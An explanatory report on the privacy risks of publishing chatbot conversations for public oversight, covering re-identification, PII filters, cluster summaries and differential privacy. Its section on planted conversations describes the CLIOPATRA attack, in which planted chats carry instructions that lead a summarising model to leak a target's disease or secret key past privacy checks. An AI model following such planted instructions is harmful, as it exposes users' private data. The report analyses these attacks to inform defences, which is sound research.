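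The UK's Information Commissioner's Office uses a more practical test, which is whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone in the data. This intruder is competent and will use any publicly available resource. Anthropic assumes the intruder also has the most capable AI models. It adds in an appendix that an attack can succeed without narrowing the candidates down to one. For example, learning that one of 20 identifiable people likes swimming does little harm, but learning that one of them wants to end a relationship could do a lot.

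Taken literally, the first criterion is almost impossible for a long transcript to meet, because the full text is a combination of details that belongs to one person. The risk of identification then depends largely on what other data an intruder could match with the transcript. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026 and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked such content, 11 also sent the user's email address. A tracking company with those records could match a published prompt to an email address, even if the prompt contained no personal facts.

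A provider can measure the risk by hiring testers to act as intruders. Unlike outside researchers, it can check the testers' guesses against its account records. Suppose the testers try to identify the writers of 1,000 altered transcripts, drawn at random from a release of 10,000, and identify nobody. By the rule of three, they might still be able to identify up to 0.3 per cent of the writers in the full release, or 30 people. A future intruder may do better. Li points out that more of the interviewed scientists will become identifiable as they publish the projects they described.

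### What users expect

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and 47 per cent had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT. When asked how much they agreed that their chats would stay private, respondents averaged 40 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The survey also asked people to judge hypothetical scenarios in which someone received their conversations. Their judgments depended detectably on whether the company had asked for consent or at least informed users, whether it had anonymised the conversations, and whether it had removed personal information. The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference, even when the recipient was a university or the purpose was to study the risks of AI to society. A provider therefore can't assume that users will accept publication just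 because it serves public oversight.

The safeguards had small effects. In the baseline scenario, a hospital received anonymised conversations with personal information removed and with the users' prior consent. Participants rated the appropriateness of this at about 41 on average, below the neutral point of 50. Sharing conversations without telling users lowered the rating by about 4 points, and leaving personal information in lowered it by 2. The participants were not a representative sample of Americans, and people may react differently to a real request than to an invented one. But the results give little reason to think most users would be comfortable with a public release, however carefully the provider redacted it.

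### Removing identifiers automatically

The usual first defence is software that finds and masks identifiers. OpenAI Privacy Filter is a free model, small enough to run on a laptop, that marks names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Its recall, the share of personal information it finds, depends heavily on the text. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports recall of 98.0 per cent on its main benchmark, a large collection of synthetic texts, but 79.5 per cent on synthetic legal questions and medical consultations. Training the filter on a tenth of the second dataset raised recall on that dataset to 96.0 per cent.

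Small error rates add up over a conversation. If a transcript contains ten identifiers and the filter has an independent 98 per cent chance of catching each one, it has an 18 per cent chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If the catch rate is 79.5 per cent, that chance rises to 90 per cent. These figures are only rough because the published rates count word fragments, not whole identifiers.

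The filter also relies on clues in the surrounding text. In another synthetic test, it found 92 per cent of phone numbers when a description such as "my home landline number" came first, but 32 per cent when the number stood alone. Recall across 13 languages outside the main benchmark ranged from 80 per cent in Hausa to 93 per cent in Portuguese, so the filter would protect some users less than others.

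*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an outside evaluation of the filter on 32 datasets, reports F1 scores of 0.86 on synthetic personal data, 0.60 on customer support and 0.46 on medical and legal text. The last score is low partly because that dataset's definition of personal information covers only the author's own details, so the filter loses points for masking a relative's name. The filter also performed much worse on non-Latin scripts.

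Imperfect filtering already affects ChatGPT users. In September 2026, 404 Media reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. According to the article, the contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. 404 Media saw some of the real prompts, so the text reached a journalist even though access was restricted to contractors, and a public release would not have that restriction.

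Perfect masking would not be enough either, because it leaves the descriptions around the names. Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their invented interviews, chosen from those in which at least one model had already identified the person. Masking the remaining named entities, such as places and organisations, changed only 0.42 per cent of the text's characters, and the most successful model still identified 85 per cent of the people.

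In Ruth's conversation, a perfect filter would mask her name, the village, Tom and his farm. It would leave "the only vet in the village" and the text of the newsletter notice, so a stranger could still find her with one search. A doctor could judge the advice because the illness and both doses would remain. But a less reliable filter might mistake "Addison" for a person's name, and the doctor would then have to guess which disease Ruth had.

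Other failures cannot be checked once identifiers are removed, such as when an assistant invents a criminal conviction for a named councillor. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that excess redaction can remove context needed for auditing, and they describe the filter as one layer of protection, not a guarantee of anonymity. A provider can preserve some of that context by replacing names with consistent labels, such as PERSON_1 and PERSON_2, so that readers can tell who did what.

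### Generalising details

A provider can replace the precise descriptions that a name filter misses with broader ones, for example a village with a region or an exact age with a range. In Ruth's case, "the only vet in Glenmarrow" could become "someone who works with animals", and the text she pasted could become "a notice about surgery hours". If one adult in 100 works with animals, about 50 people in the country would fit that description and have the illness, compared with two or three before.

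The provider should start by removing the facts that strangers can look up. To judge the advice, an auditor needs to know Ruth's illness, medicine and dose, but not her job or village. If the published version called her medicine only "a daily tablet", the auditor couldn't tell whether 10 mg was half her normal dose or twice as much.

Some risk would remain even if the provider kept only the medical facts. A friend who knew about Ruth's illness and remembered her vomiting that week might recognise her and learn what she had asked. This risk is smaller than that of a stranger finding her through the newsletter, because the friend would already have to know a good deal about her. Leaving out the exact date would reduce the risk further.

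*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) points out that the details that make people identifiable are often the ones researchers need. For example, whether an assistant gave a tenant correct legal advice may depend on the town, the date of the lease and the type of landlord. In a small town, these details together could identify the tenant, but a lawyer could not check the advice without them.

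Generalisation can also make an assistant look worse than it was. If the provider replaces a user's exact dose with "a tablet", the assistant appears to have recommended a dose without knowing the current one. The provider should therefore mark every altered passage so that readers don't think the user was vague.

### Dropping sensitive topics

Removing every conversation about health, sex, crime or similar subjects protects those users more reliably than editing does, because none of their text appears. But like any exclusion, it can hide a type of failure. In the earlier sample, removing the 2,000 conversations about medicines would also remove all 40 cases of unsafe advice.

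The provider can avoid this error by counting failures before it removes anything, then publishing the total of 40 and the number of conversations it withheld under each topic. This corrects the rate, but outside doctors still couldn't check whether the 40 answers were unsafe or whether the judge model missed others.

The method also misses sensitive material in conversations that are mainly about something else. Ruth's conversation begins as a request to edit a notice, so a classifier that looked only at her first message would keep it. Information can also be harmful when the topic isn't obviously sensitive. Li notes that some of the interviewed scientists criticised colleagues, admitted to doubts about their own skills or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. A topic filter would probably label all of these remarks as work.

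### Rewriting by a model

Rewriting a transcript with a language model defeats searches for exact phrases, including the newsletter notice and any prompt that a tracking company has recorded. It does much less against an intruder who reads for facts. Pham and colleagues ran users' prompts through one tool that changes writing style and another that removes identifiers and distinctive habits, such as emoji and catchphrases. Neither tool substantially reduced the share of users they could match, probably because the topics stayed the same.

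Wen and Li's test on 143 interviews directly compares several methods. Their average covers 12 model set-ups, some of them weak, so the last column is a better guide to what a determined intruder could achieve. All the rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary conversations, because the test used only interviews that a model had already solved.

| Change to the text | Average share identified | Share identified by the most successful model |
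|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 97% |
| Masking named entities | 62% | 85% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing everything | 46% | 66% |
| Paraphrasing only the passages likely to identify someone | 48% | 73% |
| Deleting those passages | 35% | 56% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34% | 57% |

Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks, including the attacking models' searches, to find passages likely to identify someone. Deleting those passages removed only 2.6 per cent of the text but protected people better than paraphrasing all of it. This suggests that a provider should first try to identify people from its own transcripts, then edit the details that made this possible.

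False details worked about as well, but at least one model still identified the person in 99 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest and treated them as transcription errors. False details can also harm bystanders. If the provider turned Ruth into a dentist in another village, readers might attribute her illness to the dentist who really works there. Attacking models already misidentify people. When the right person appeared in a model's search results but the model gave another answer, it named a specific wrong person 82 per cent of the time.

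Paraphrasing also damages the record in ways that readers cannot see. In a rewritten version of Ruth's conversation, the assistant might advise a person with a hormone deficiency who feels unwell to reduce their medication. A doctor might find that advice questionable, but would not know that Ruth was vomiting or that the assistant had told her to halve her dose. The rewriting model might also soften a rude reply, tidy up an ambiguous question or correct the mistake that the auditor is looking for. Evidence of tone, flattery or distress is especially likely to disappear.

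A more careful provider would rewrite only the user's side and keep the assistant's reply word for word, except where it repeats an identifying detail. Someone with access to both versions would also need to compare a random sample and publish how often the rewriting changed a judgement about the assistant's failure. Providers could instead publish synthetic conversations, some of which come with formal privacy guarantees, but auditors could not use them as proof of what an assistant told a real user.

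### Asking for consent

With Ruth's explicit consent, a provider could publish her conversation almost unchanged and keep all the evidence. By consenting, she accepts the risk of being identified but doesn't reduce it. Her consent is only meaningful if she understands how large that risk is.

The Anthropic Interviewer release shows how easily that understanding can be mistaken. According to Li, the script for the general workforce interviews included the statement "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". When Li reported the identifications, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants who had read only the statement in the script could reasonably have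 expected more protection.

General consent at sign-up is weaker still, because people cannot know what they will later tell the assistant. A provider could instead contact Ruth after selecting her conversation, show her the exact text it wants to publish and explain that AI tools might identify her from it. She could then delete the newsletter notice or refuse altogether. The provider could also use the message to warn her that the advice was dangerous. But she cannot consent for Tom, so the provider would have to remove the mentions of his operation and his farm. She also could not fully withdraw her consent later, since other people might already have copied the file.

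People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the provider should calculate the failure rate from the whole sample and use the consented transcripts only as examples to check. There may be few of these. Suppose the judge flagged 40 people as having received unsafe medical advice, 12 of them agreed, and outside doctors confirmed the failure in all 12. Even if those 12 were a random selection, up to 22 per cent of the judge's positive labels could still be wrong (at 95 per cent confidence, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

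## Publishing machine-written summaries instead of transcripts

A provider can avoid publishing anyone's words by releasing descriptions of groups of similar conversations, with the size of each group. Ruth's conversation might then be one of several hundred under a heading such as "Advise on medication doses during illness". Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such a system, which it called Clio until 2026 and now calls Anthropic Insights.

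### From conversations to described groups

The provider first draws a sample of conversations, usually at random. In the 2024 version that Tamkin and colleagues describe, software then takes the sample through six steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Its instructions ask for at most two sentences, without names or other identifying details.
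2. A second model turns each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups. It starts with k centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Each round reduces the sum of the squared distances between the answers and their centres.
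4. The software discards any group that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 answers from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description, again without private details.
6. In a separate check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). The software removes groups rated 1 or 2.

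A model then arranges the groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that readers can browse from broad headings down to narrow ones. Some questions have fixed answers, such as a harm score from 1 to 5, and the software counts the answers. For the three outside studies in its 2026 pilot, Anthropic's staff also read every description before sharing it.

For Ruth, the answer in the first step might be "The user asked for help with a notice and for advice about a medicine while ill." This would omit her village and her job, but it would also omit the assistant's advice to halve her dose, so a doctor reading the release could not tell that anything had gone wrong. The provider could add a question about whether the assistant gave unsafe advice, but readers would have only the model's verdict.

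### What Anthropic has checked

Reviewers at Anthropic compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. Most errors occurred in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests but usually kept the more harmful ones. The reviewers also checked 5,904 conversations in 183 groups and found that, on average, about 3 per cent of a group's conversations did not clearly belong there.

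To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. The system assigned 94 per cent of them to the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy was lower, at 84 per cent, on a second set about harmful subjects, partly because some of the categories overlapped. Real conversations may be harder to sort, since Claude both wrote and sorted the test set.

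An accuracy of 94 per cent is still too low to measure a rare topic. Suppose a topic accounts for 0.1 per cent of conversations, and the 6 per cent that are misclassified are spread evenly over the other 19 topics. The system would correctly place 0.094 per cent of all conversations under the rare topic and wrongly add another 0.32 per cent. The reported share would be 0.41 per cent, about four times the true share.

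These accuracy figures also apply only to topics. Anthropic warns that the original study did not validate questions asking Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotions, and that nobody should cite the published accuracy to support such results. An audit of failures depends on questions about behaviour. The closest evidence in the 2024 study is a rank correlation of 0.84 between how people and Claude ranked the 200 conversations by potential harm. They largely agreed on which conversations were worse, but a rank correlation doesn't measure whether they agreed on how many were harmful.

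Google's ATLAS system works similarly but replaces k-means with a method that links similar summaries and repeatedly merges the closest neighbours. The final dataset has 550,407 groups, averaging about 27 interactions each. Iscenko and colleagues then matched the groups to official lists of occupations and tasks. On synthetic conversations, matching accuracy was 72 per cent among 23 broad occupational groups, 42 per cent among 1,016 job titles and 23 per cent among 18,797 tasks.

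### Why group sizes are weak evidence of failure rates

If an auditor asks what the assistant did wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a fault in every one, however trivial. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might label someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking it, because reading is sedentary. Letting Claude give an answer such as "nothing notable" reduces this problem. A provider can also use a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first.

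Group names also tend to exaggerate. Under the instructions for naming broader groups, names that "clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", which helps a safety team notice problems but makes ordinary conversations look worse. Ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats may become "overconfidence". A name also tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in a group, so 500 conversations under an alarming heading may not all fit it.

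Group sizes are unstable because k-means draws boundaries through a continuous spread of conversations, and two runs on the same data produce different groups. Small differences in how Claude words its answers can also split one topic across several groups. If a group grows from 300 conversations to 400 from one month to the next, the boundary may have moved while users' behaviour stayed the same.

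Each conversation also goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10 per cent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Ruth's conversation might be grouped under "Edit notices and announcements". If many people raise medical questions in the middle of other tasks, the size of the medical group will understate how often the assistant gives medical advice.

Results also depend on how the researcher words the question. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the company's own teams revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups instead tested their questions on WildChat, and some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results for one Oxford group question because it strongly suspected that poor wording had distorted them.

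Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended groups to learn what each category contains. An auditor could have a judge model label whether the assistant recommended a change of dose, with "yes", "no" and "unclear" as the only answers. The categories would then stay the same from month to month, though the judge model would still make some labeling errors.

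An independent record can sometimes reveal those errors. In a study of its coding agent, Anthropic compared its classifier's labels with automatic records of what the agent had done. More than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. The comparison is a good check for false alarms, but it does not show how many such sessions the classifier missed. Unsafe medical advice has no such automatic record, so a qualified person has to read a sample.

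Open-ended groups are more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to count. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's harm scores with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers, group by group, and found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. A provider that finds such a problem can define a fixed category for it and measure it properly.

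### What a minimum group size hides

A minimum group size protects people because a reader cannot tell which member of the group a detail came from. It also prevents the release from showing smaller groups. If the minimum is 50 conversations and the sample contains 250,000, no published group can be smaller than 0.02 per cent of the sample.

The earlier sample of 100,000 conversations contained 40 cases of unsafe advice about medicines. With a minimum group size of 50, the software would discard a group containing only those cases. They probably wouldn't form a group, because the software would sort them by subject, such as diabetes or painkillers, and mix them with harmless conversations. A fixed category for unsafe advice about medicines would bring the 40 cases together, but the provider might suppress that count as well. In that case, the provider should at least publish "fewer than 50",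 which would show that the rate measured by the judge model was below 0.05 per cent.

Readers can sometimes work out a suppressed number. In an example from Anthropic, 70 per cent of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 per cent show medium frustration, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation. A provider that wants to prevent it can merge the smallest category with another before publishing.

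When Anthropic uses the system to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the removal of private descriptions. Authorised staff can then trace results to individual accounts. This is reasonable for enforcement, but the public version cannot show the small groups that Anthropic's own investigators can see. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that, even without a minimum, the system is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies patterns across many conversations.

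### An attack with planted conversations

Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply a formal privacy guarantee to free-text descriptions, so they relied on several imperfect protections and tested the result by having a model rate material from 5,000 conversations. The model found private information in about 10 per cent of the original conversations and 1.5 per cent of their summaries, and it rated no group description 3 or below. But the test used ordinary conversations, and nobody tried to defeat the system.

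*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), first released in March, tested what such an attacker could do. The attacker knows a few facts about a target and wants to learn, for example, what disease that person has. The attacker uses several accounts to submit many chats that mention the known facts, so that the software groups them with the target's conversation. The planted chats also contain instructions that lead the naming model to include medical details in its description. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats. The group is then kept only if the target's conversation joins it, and that conversation is the only real one in the group.

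The researchers rebuilt the system from Anthropic's published design. They ran it on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus one invented medical chat, and repeated this for 100 invented patients. Their attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom, as well as the models in use, the minimum group size and the list of possible diseases. The researchers also assumed that the patient's conversation and all the planted chats were in the sample.

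With Claude models running the system, the attacker named the correct disease in 39 per cent of cases. A model that guessed from the known facts alone was right in 22 per cent. With Qwen models, the attacker was right in 81 per cent. These figures include guesses the attacker made when the output revealed nothing, but the attacker could tell which answers were based on leaks, and those were always right. A revised version of the paper reports that the attack extracted information from up to 65 per cent of chats, with nearly every answer correct.

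The researchers also tried to extract a password-like key from 100 invented requests to build an app. They succeeded in 56 cases, and the chance of guessing the key was essentially zero. The invented users had asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which may have made it more likely to appear in the first summary.

The attack becomes much weaker in larger samples, where the planted chats are less likely to be grouped with the target. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the success rate with Claude models fell from 63 per cent among 1,000 conversations to 54 per cent among 10,000 and 52 per cent among 100,000, compared with 50 per cent for guessing alone. Even in the largest sample, the attack revealed the diseases of two of the 100 patients.

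In tests across four families of models, Anthropic's automatic privacy check passed all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the top rating of 5, often because they contained no names and the symptoms seemed generic. Such a description looks harmless unless the reader knows that the group contains only one real person. Anthropic had reported 98 per cent accuracy for the check, but the private examples in its test set contained inserted details such as names and addresses.

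The same difference in definition probably explains why the two studies got different results for the first step. The Anthropic study found private information in 1.5 per cent of summaries. Annamalai and colleagues found that Claude's summaries still included the disease for 49 of their 100 medical chats. A summary that mentions a disease but no name would usually pass Anthropic's check, even though it gives this attacker what they need.

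Human reviewers might notice an oddly specific description, so the researchers also tested a version of the attack that replaced the patient's age and gender with a code number known only to the attacker. This version succeeded about as often with Claude models, though a stray number could also arouse suspicion. Urania, a similar system that adds random noise under differential privacy, reduced the attack's success much more, but its summaries were less detailed.

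Fixed categories would also make this attack much harder, because the output would have no free text that could contain a secret. Annamalai and colleagues consider open-ended extraction unlikely against OpenAI's system, which uses predefined labels and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. They argue that an attacker could still pad a group with fake users to learn something from the counts, but they did not test this.

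### The Imperial College exercise

Before publishing the results of its 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave them to a team from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more, to try to identify users or find any other breach of Anthropic's stated privacy standard. Anthropic reports that the team did neither.

The team linked one group to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because the description had kept distinctive phrases from the software. The link identified no person or organisation, and Anthropic left the group in the release. But it showed that wording from the original conversations can remain after every step. Such wording could reveal a company's internal tool, although Anthropic thinks this very unlikely because many unrelated users would have to be using it. The pilot also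 excluded business accounts.

Anthropic plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases and to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. Higher minimums will hide more failures. If the minimum rose from 50 to 500 in a sample of 250,000, the smallest visible group would rise from 0.02 to 0.2 per cent of the sample.

### Whether planting conversations is practical

The Imperial team studied finished results, so it could not have planted anything in the sample. Its failure to identify anyone is good evidence that this release was safe against people who could only read it. CLIOPATRA tested an attacker who could plant material, on a much smaller simulated release, so the two results are compatible. Anthropic and the CLIOPATRA researchers disagree about whether planting is a realistic threat.

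Anthropic considers an attack using planted chats possible, but says the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so attackers would not know when to plant their chats or what question the researchers were asking. The chats would also have to be picked in random sampling, end up in the same group and get past both automatic and human review.

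Random sampling is the best of these defences. Suppose a provider samples 250,000 conversations from 100 million, or 1 in 400. To get an average of 49 planted chats into the sample, an attacker would have to submit about 19,600, and would need many accounts because the minimum applies to accounts too. The target's own conversation would still have a 1 in 400 chance of selection, which the attacker could not increase. If the attack worked for 2 per cent of the targets in the sample, as it did among 100,000 conversations, the overall chance of success against a chosen person would be about 1 in 20,000.

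Anthropic's other arguments are less convincing. Creating many accounts is clearly possible, since Tamkin and colleagues report finding networks of automated accounts on Claude.ai. Anthropic also says the attacker's reward is moving "a handful of abstracted cluster labels", but CLIOPATRA extracted diseases and secret keys. Anthropic's threat model covers planted chats that isolate a target in a small cluster, but not planted chats that also give instructions to the model that names the clusters.

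A regular release for public oversight would also lose some of these protections. If a provider published every month and announced its questions in advance, attackers would know when to plant their chats and what to write. Oversampling suspicious conversations would help them too. In the earlier design, a flagged conversation had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so 4,900 planted chats that triggered the classifier would put about 49 into the sample. The target's conversation, if also flagged, would be four times as likely to be selected as in the random sample.

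A provider could measure the risk directly by adding invented users' conversations to its log, then letting outside testers plant chats aimed at those users before a real sample is drawn. To test the later steps as well, it could deliberately place some of the invented users and planted chats in the sample, then remove all of them before counting anything for publication.

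## Adding noise: differential privacy for counts, summaries and synthetic conversations

The planted-chat attack on group summaries works because the minimum group size is an exact cut-off, so one extra conversation can decide whether a group is published. A provider can blur the cut-off by adding a small random number to each group's size before the check. With one common type of noise and a minimum of 50, a group of 49 passes 27 per cent of the time and a group of 50 passes 73 per cent of the time. An attacker who sees the group published therefore cannot be sure that the target is in it.

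The second probability is 2.7 times the first. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on ratios like this one. Unlike redaction and automatic privacy checks, this limit doesn't depend on how well a language model follows its instructions or on what an attacker already knows.

### The definition

Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Let M be the random procedure that turns a dataset into a publication. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible publications:

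Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. In the example of the two groups, ε is 1 and δ is zero, so the factor e^ε is about 2.7.

Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Ruth asked an assistant about her illness, or odds of 1 to 9. If δ is negligible, a publication with ε = 2 can multiply those odds by at most 7.4, which would raise the neighbour's estimate to 45 per cent. With ε = 0.1 the maximum would be 11 per cent, and with ε = 10 it would be 99.96 per cent. These are worst cases, and most publications reveal far less, but a privacy budget of ε = 10 guarantees very little on its own.

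Differential privacy doesn't stop people from applying general findings to an individual. If a release shows that most people who ask about hydrocortisone have Addison's disease, a visitor who sees hydrocortisone tablets on Ruth's desk can guess her illness. The visitor could do this even if Ruth's conversation had never been in the data.

### Sensitivity, noise and the budget

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the result. A count of conversations that contain a failure has a sensitivity of 1. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method for single counts, adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 × sensitivity/ε. With ε = 1, the standard deviation for this count is about 1.4 conversations.

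The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from a normal distribution and suits releases in which one record affects many numbers. It measures sensitivity as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a conversation adds 1 to each of 21 counts, the sensitivity, Δ, is √21, or about 4.6, and not 21. The provider then looks for the smallest standard deviation σ that satisfies:

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

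Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a given ε and δ, doubling the sensitivity doubles the noise.

Each further release about the same records uses up more of the budget. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic rule, called composition, that the epsilons add up. Two tables with ε = 1 therefore use 2 in total. If the tables cover separate records, such as conversations from different days, the total stays at 1. Anyone can analyse a published table as often as they like without weakening the guarantee.

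The definition does not specify what counts as one record. It could be a message, a conversation or everything a person has ever typed, and the same ε protects much more in the last case than in the first. According to *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, the most common unit is one person, while Apple protects what one person submits on a single day. Readers therefore need to know both ε and the unit to understand a provider's guarantee.

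### Why real transcripts cannot qualify

A provider might hope that random sampling is protection enough, since each conversation has only a small chance of appearing. Suppose it publishes 100,000 conversations, word for word, out of 100 million. Let S be every possible publication that contains Ruth's exact conversation. If her conversation is in the log, the probability of S is 1 in 1,000. If it isn't, the probability is practically zero, because nobody else would have typed the same text. Multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero, so the definition requires:

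0.001 ≤ 0 + δ

The release can therefore satisfy the definition only if δ is at least 0.001, however large ε is. Here, a δ of 0.001 allows the full exposure of 100,000 conversations. δ should be well below 1/N, where N is the number of records, because even δ = 1/N would permit publishing one randomly chosen conversation in full.

This argument still applies to redacted text if it contains a passage that could only have come from one conversation. It also applies to rewriting conversations one at a time. *SynBench* (2025), a test suite for private text generation, excludes methods that turn each real text into one synthetic text. Such methods either break the guarantee or need local differential privacy, which adds enough noise to hide each text on its own. A doctor reading a conversation protected to that standard would learn almost nothing about what the assistant had told Ruth.

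A provider can still publish transcripts with their authors' explicit consent, but those transcripts fall outside the guarantee.

### The noise in OpenAI Signals

OpenAI uses the Gaussian mechanism in Signals. The settings below come from its data dictionary for version 1.0, and the current version, 3.0, may use different ones.

The target for version 1.0 is ε = 2 and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of messages in the period. The software counts the sampled messages in each cell of each table, such as messages in June 2025 from people with typically masculine first names. It adds independent noise to every count, turns the noisy counts into shares and rounds the shares to three decimal places.

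OpenAI lists 24 sets of statistics. One message can affect at most 21 of them, because some cover only India and others only the United States, and it falls into at most one cell in each. No message has a weight above 1.5, so the sensitivity is:

Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) = 1.5 × √21 ≈ 6.87

OpenAI then reduces the noise to take account of sampling. If a message has only a small chance s of entering the sample, the sample can receive weaker protection while the guarantee for all messages stays the same. The adjusted settings are:

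ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s)

δ′ = δ/s

The dictionary does not give the value of N, so readers have to assume one to calculate the noise. OpenAI's latest figure is still 2.5 billion messages a day, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*. If all of them were eligible, there would be about 75 billion a month, and a sample of 100,000 would include one in 750,000. Then ε′ is ln(1 + 6.39 × 750,000), or about 15.4, and δ′ is 1 in 100,000. The formula for the Gaussian mechanism gives noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4 messages per cell, compared with about 22 without the adjustment for sampling.

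The true number is smaller because of the exclusions from Signals, but even halving the assumed volume would raise the noise only to about 2.5 messages.

For most cells in a table that covers the whole monthly sample, the noise is much smaller than the sampling error:

| Messages in the cell | Share of the sample | Sampling error (standard deviation) | Privacy noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
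| 20,000 | 20% | 126 messages | 2.4 messages |
| 1,000 | 1% | 31 messages | 2.4 messages |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10 messages | 2.4 messages |
| 6 | 0.006% | 2.4 messages | 2.4 messages |

Rounding removes more detail than the noise does. A step of 0.001 corresponds to 100 messages in such a table, so a category with fewer than 50 would usually appear as zero. If OpenAI published failure rates in this format, the rate of unsafe help with self-harm, which Williams and colleagues measured at 3.7 per 100,000 replies, would appear as zero. Noise matters more in small groups. In a sample of 200 messages from one place, it shifts a share by about 1.2 percentage points, while the sampling error for a share of 20 per cent is 2.8 points.

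The noise can be this low only because outsiders don't know which messages OpenAI drew. Within the sample, the guarantee is ε′ = 15.4, which allows one message to change the probability of a given result by a factor of nearly five million. In the worst case, an attacker would know every other sampled message and its labels, and would start with even odds on whether one further message was drawn. With unrounded tables, that attacker could guess correctly up to 92 per cent of the time. A real attacker is unlikely to know so much, and the tables contain only broad labels such as "Practical Guidance". But a provider that used the same method should keep the list of sampled messages secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the draw.

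### Protecting a message or a person

OpenAI describes its guarantee as message-level privacy. For someone who sends k messages, the standard rule for groups of records multiplies ε by k and increases δ even faster:

δ for k messages = δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 2 and δ = 1 in 75 billion, this exceeds 1 when k reaches 14. A probability can't be higher than 1, so by this rule the guarantee places no limit on what the tables could reveal about a person who sent 14 messages in the month. The average user sends many more than that, 75 if a billion people send 75 billion messages.

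Sampling still protects these people in practice. Someone who sends 300 messages a month has about a 1 in 2,500 chance that OpenAI draws any of them that month, and about a 1 in 12 million chance that it draws two or more. Over the 27 months that Signals now covers, the chance that at least one message was drawn is about 1 per cent at current volumes. The missing user-level guarantee seems a minor weakness in Signals because it publishes only broad shares, but it would be a serious one in a release based on people's whole histories.

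User-level protection need not make broad shares much less accurate. Suppose a provider draws 100,000 of a billion users and takes one message from each. It weights each message by the number its user sent divided by the average of 75, up to a maximum weight of 10. One user could change the same 21 tables by up to 10 each, so the sensitivity would be 10 × √21, or about 46. For ε = 2 and a δ of one in a billion, the noise would be about 21 messages per cell, or 0.02 per cent of the sample. The larger weights would increase the sampling error, and the cap would underrepresent anyone who sent more than 750 messages. The guarantee would also cover only one month. Adding the monthly values gives a total ε of 54 for a person who used the assistant in all 27 months, although more careful accounting gives a lower figure.

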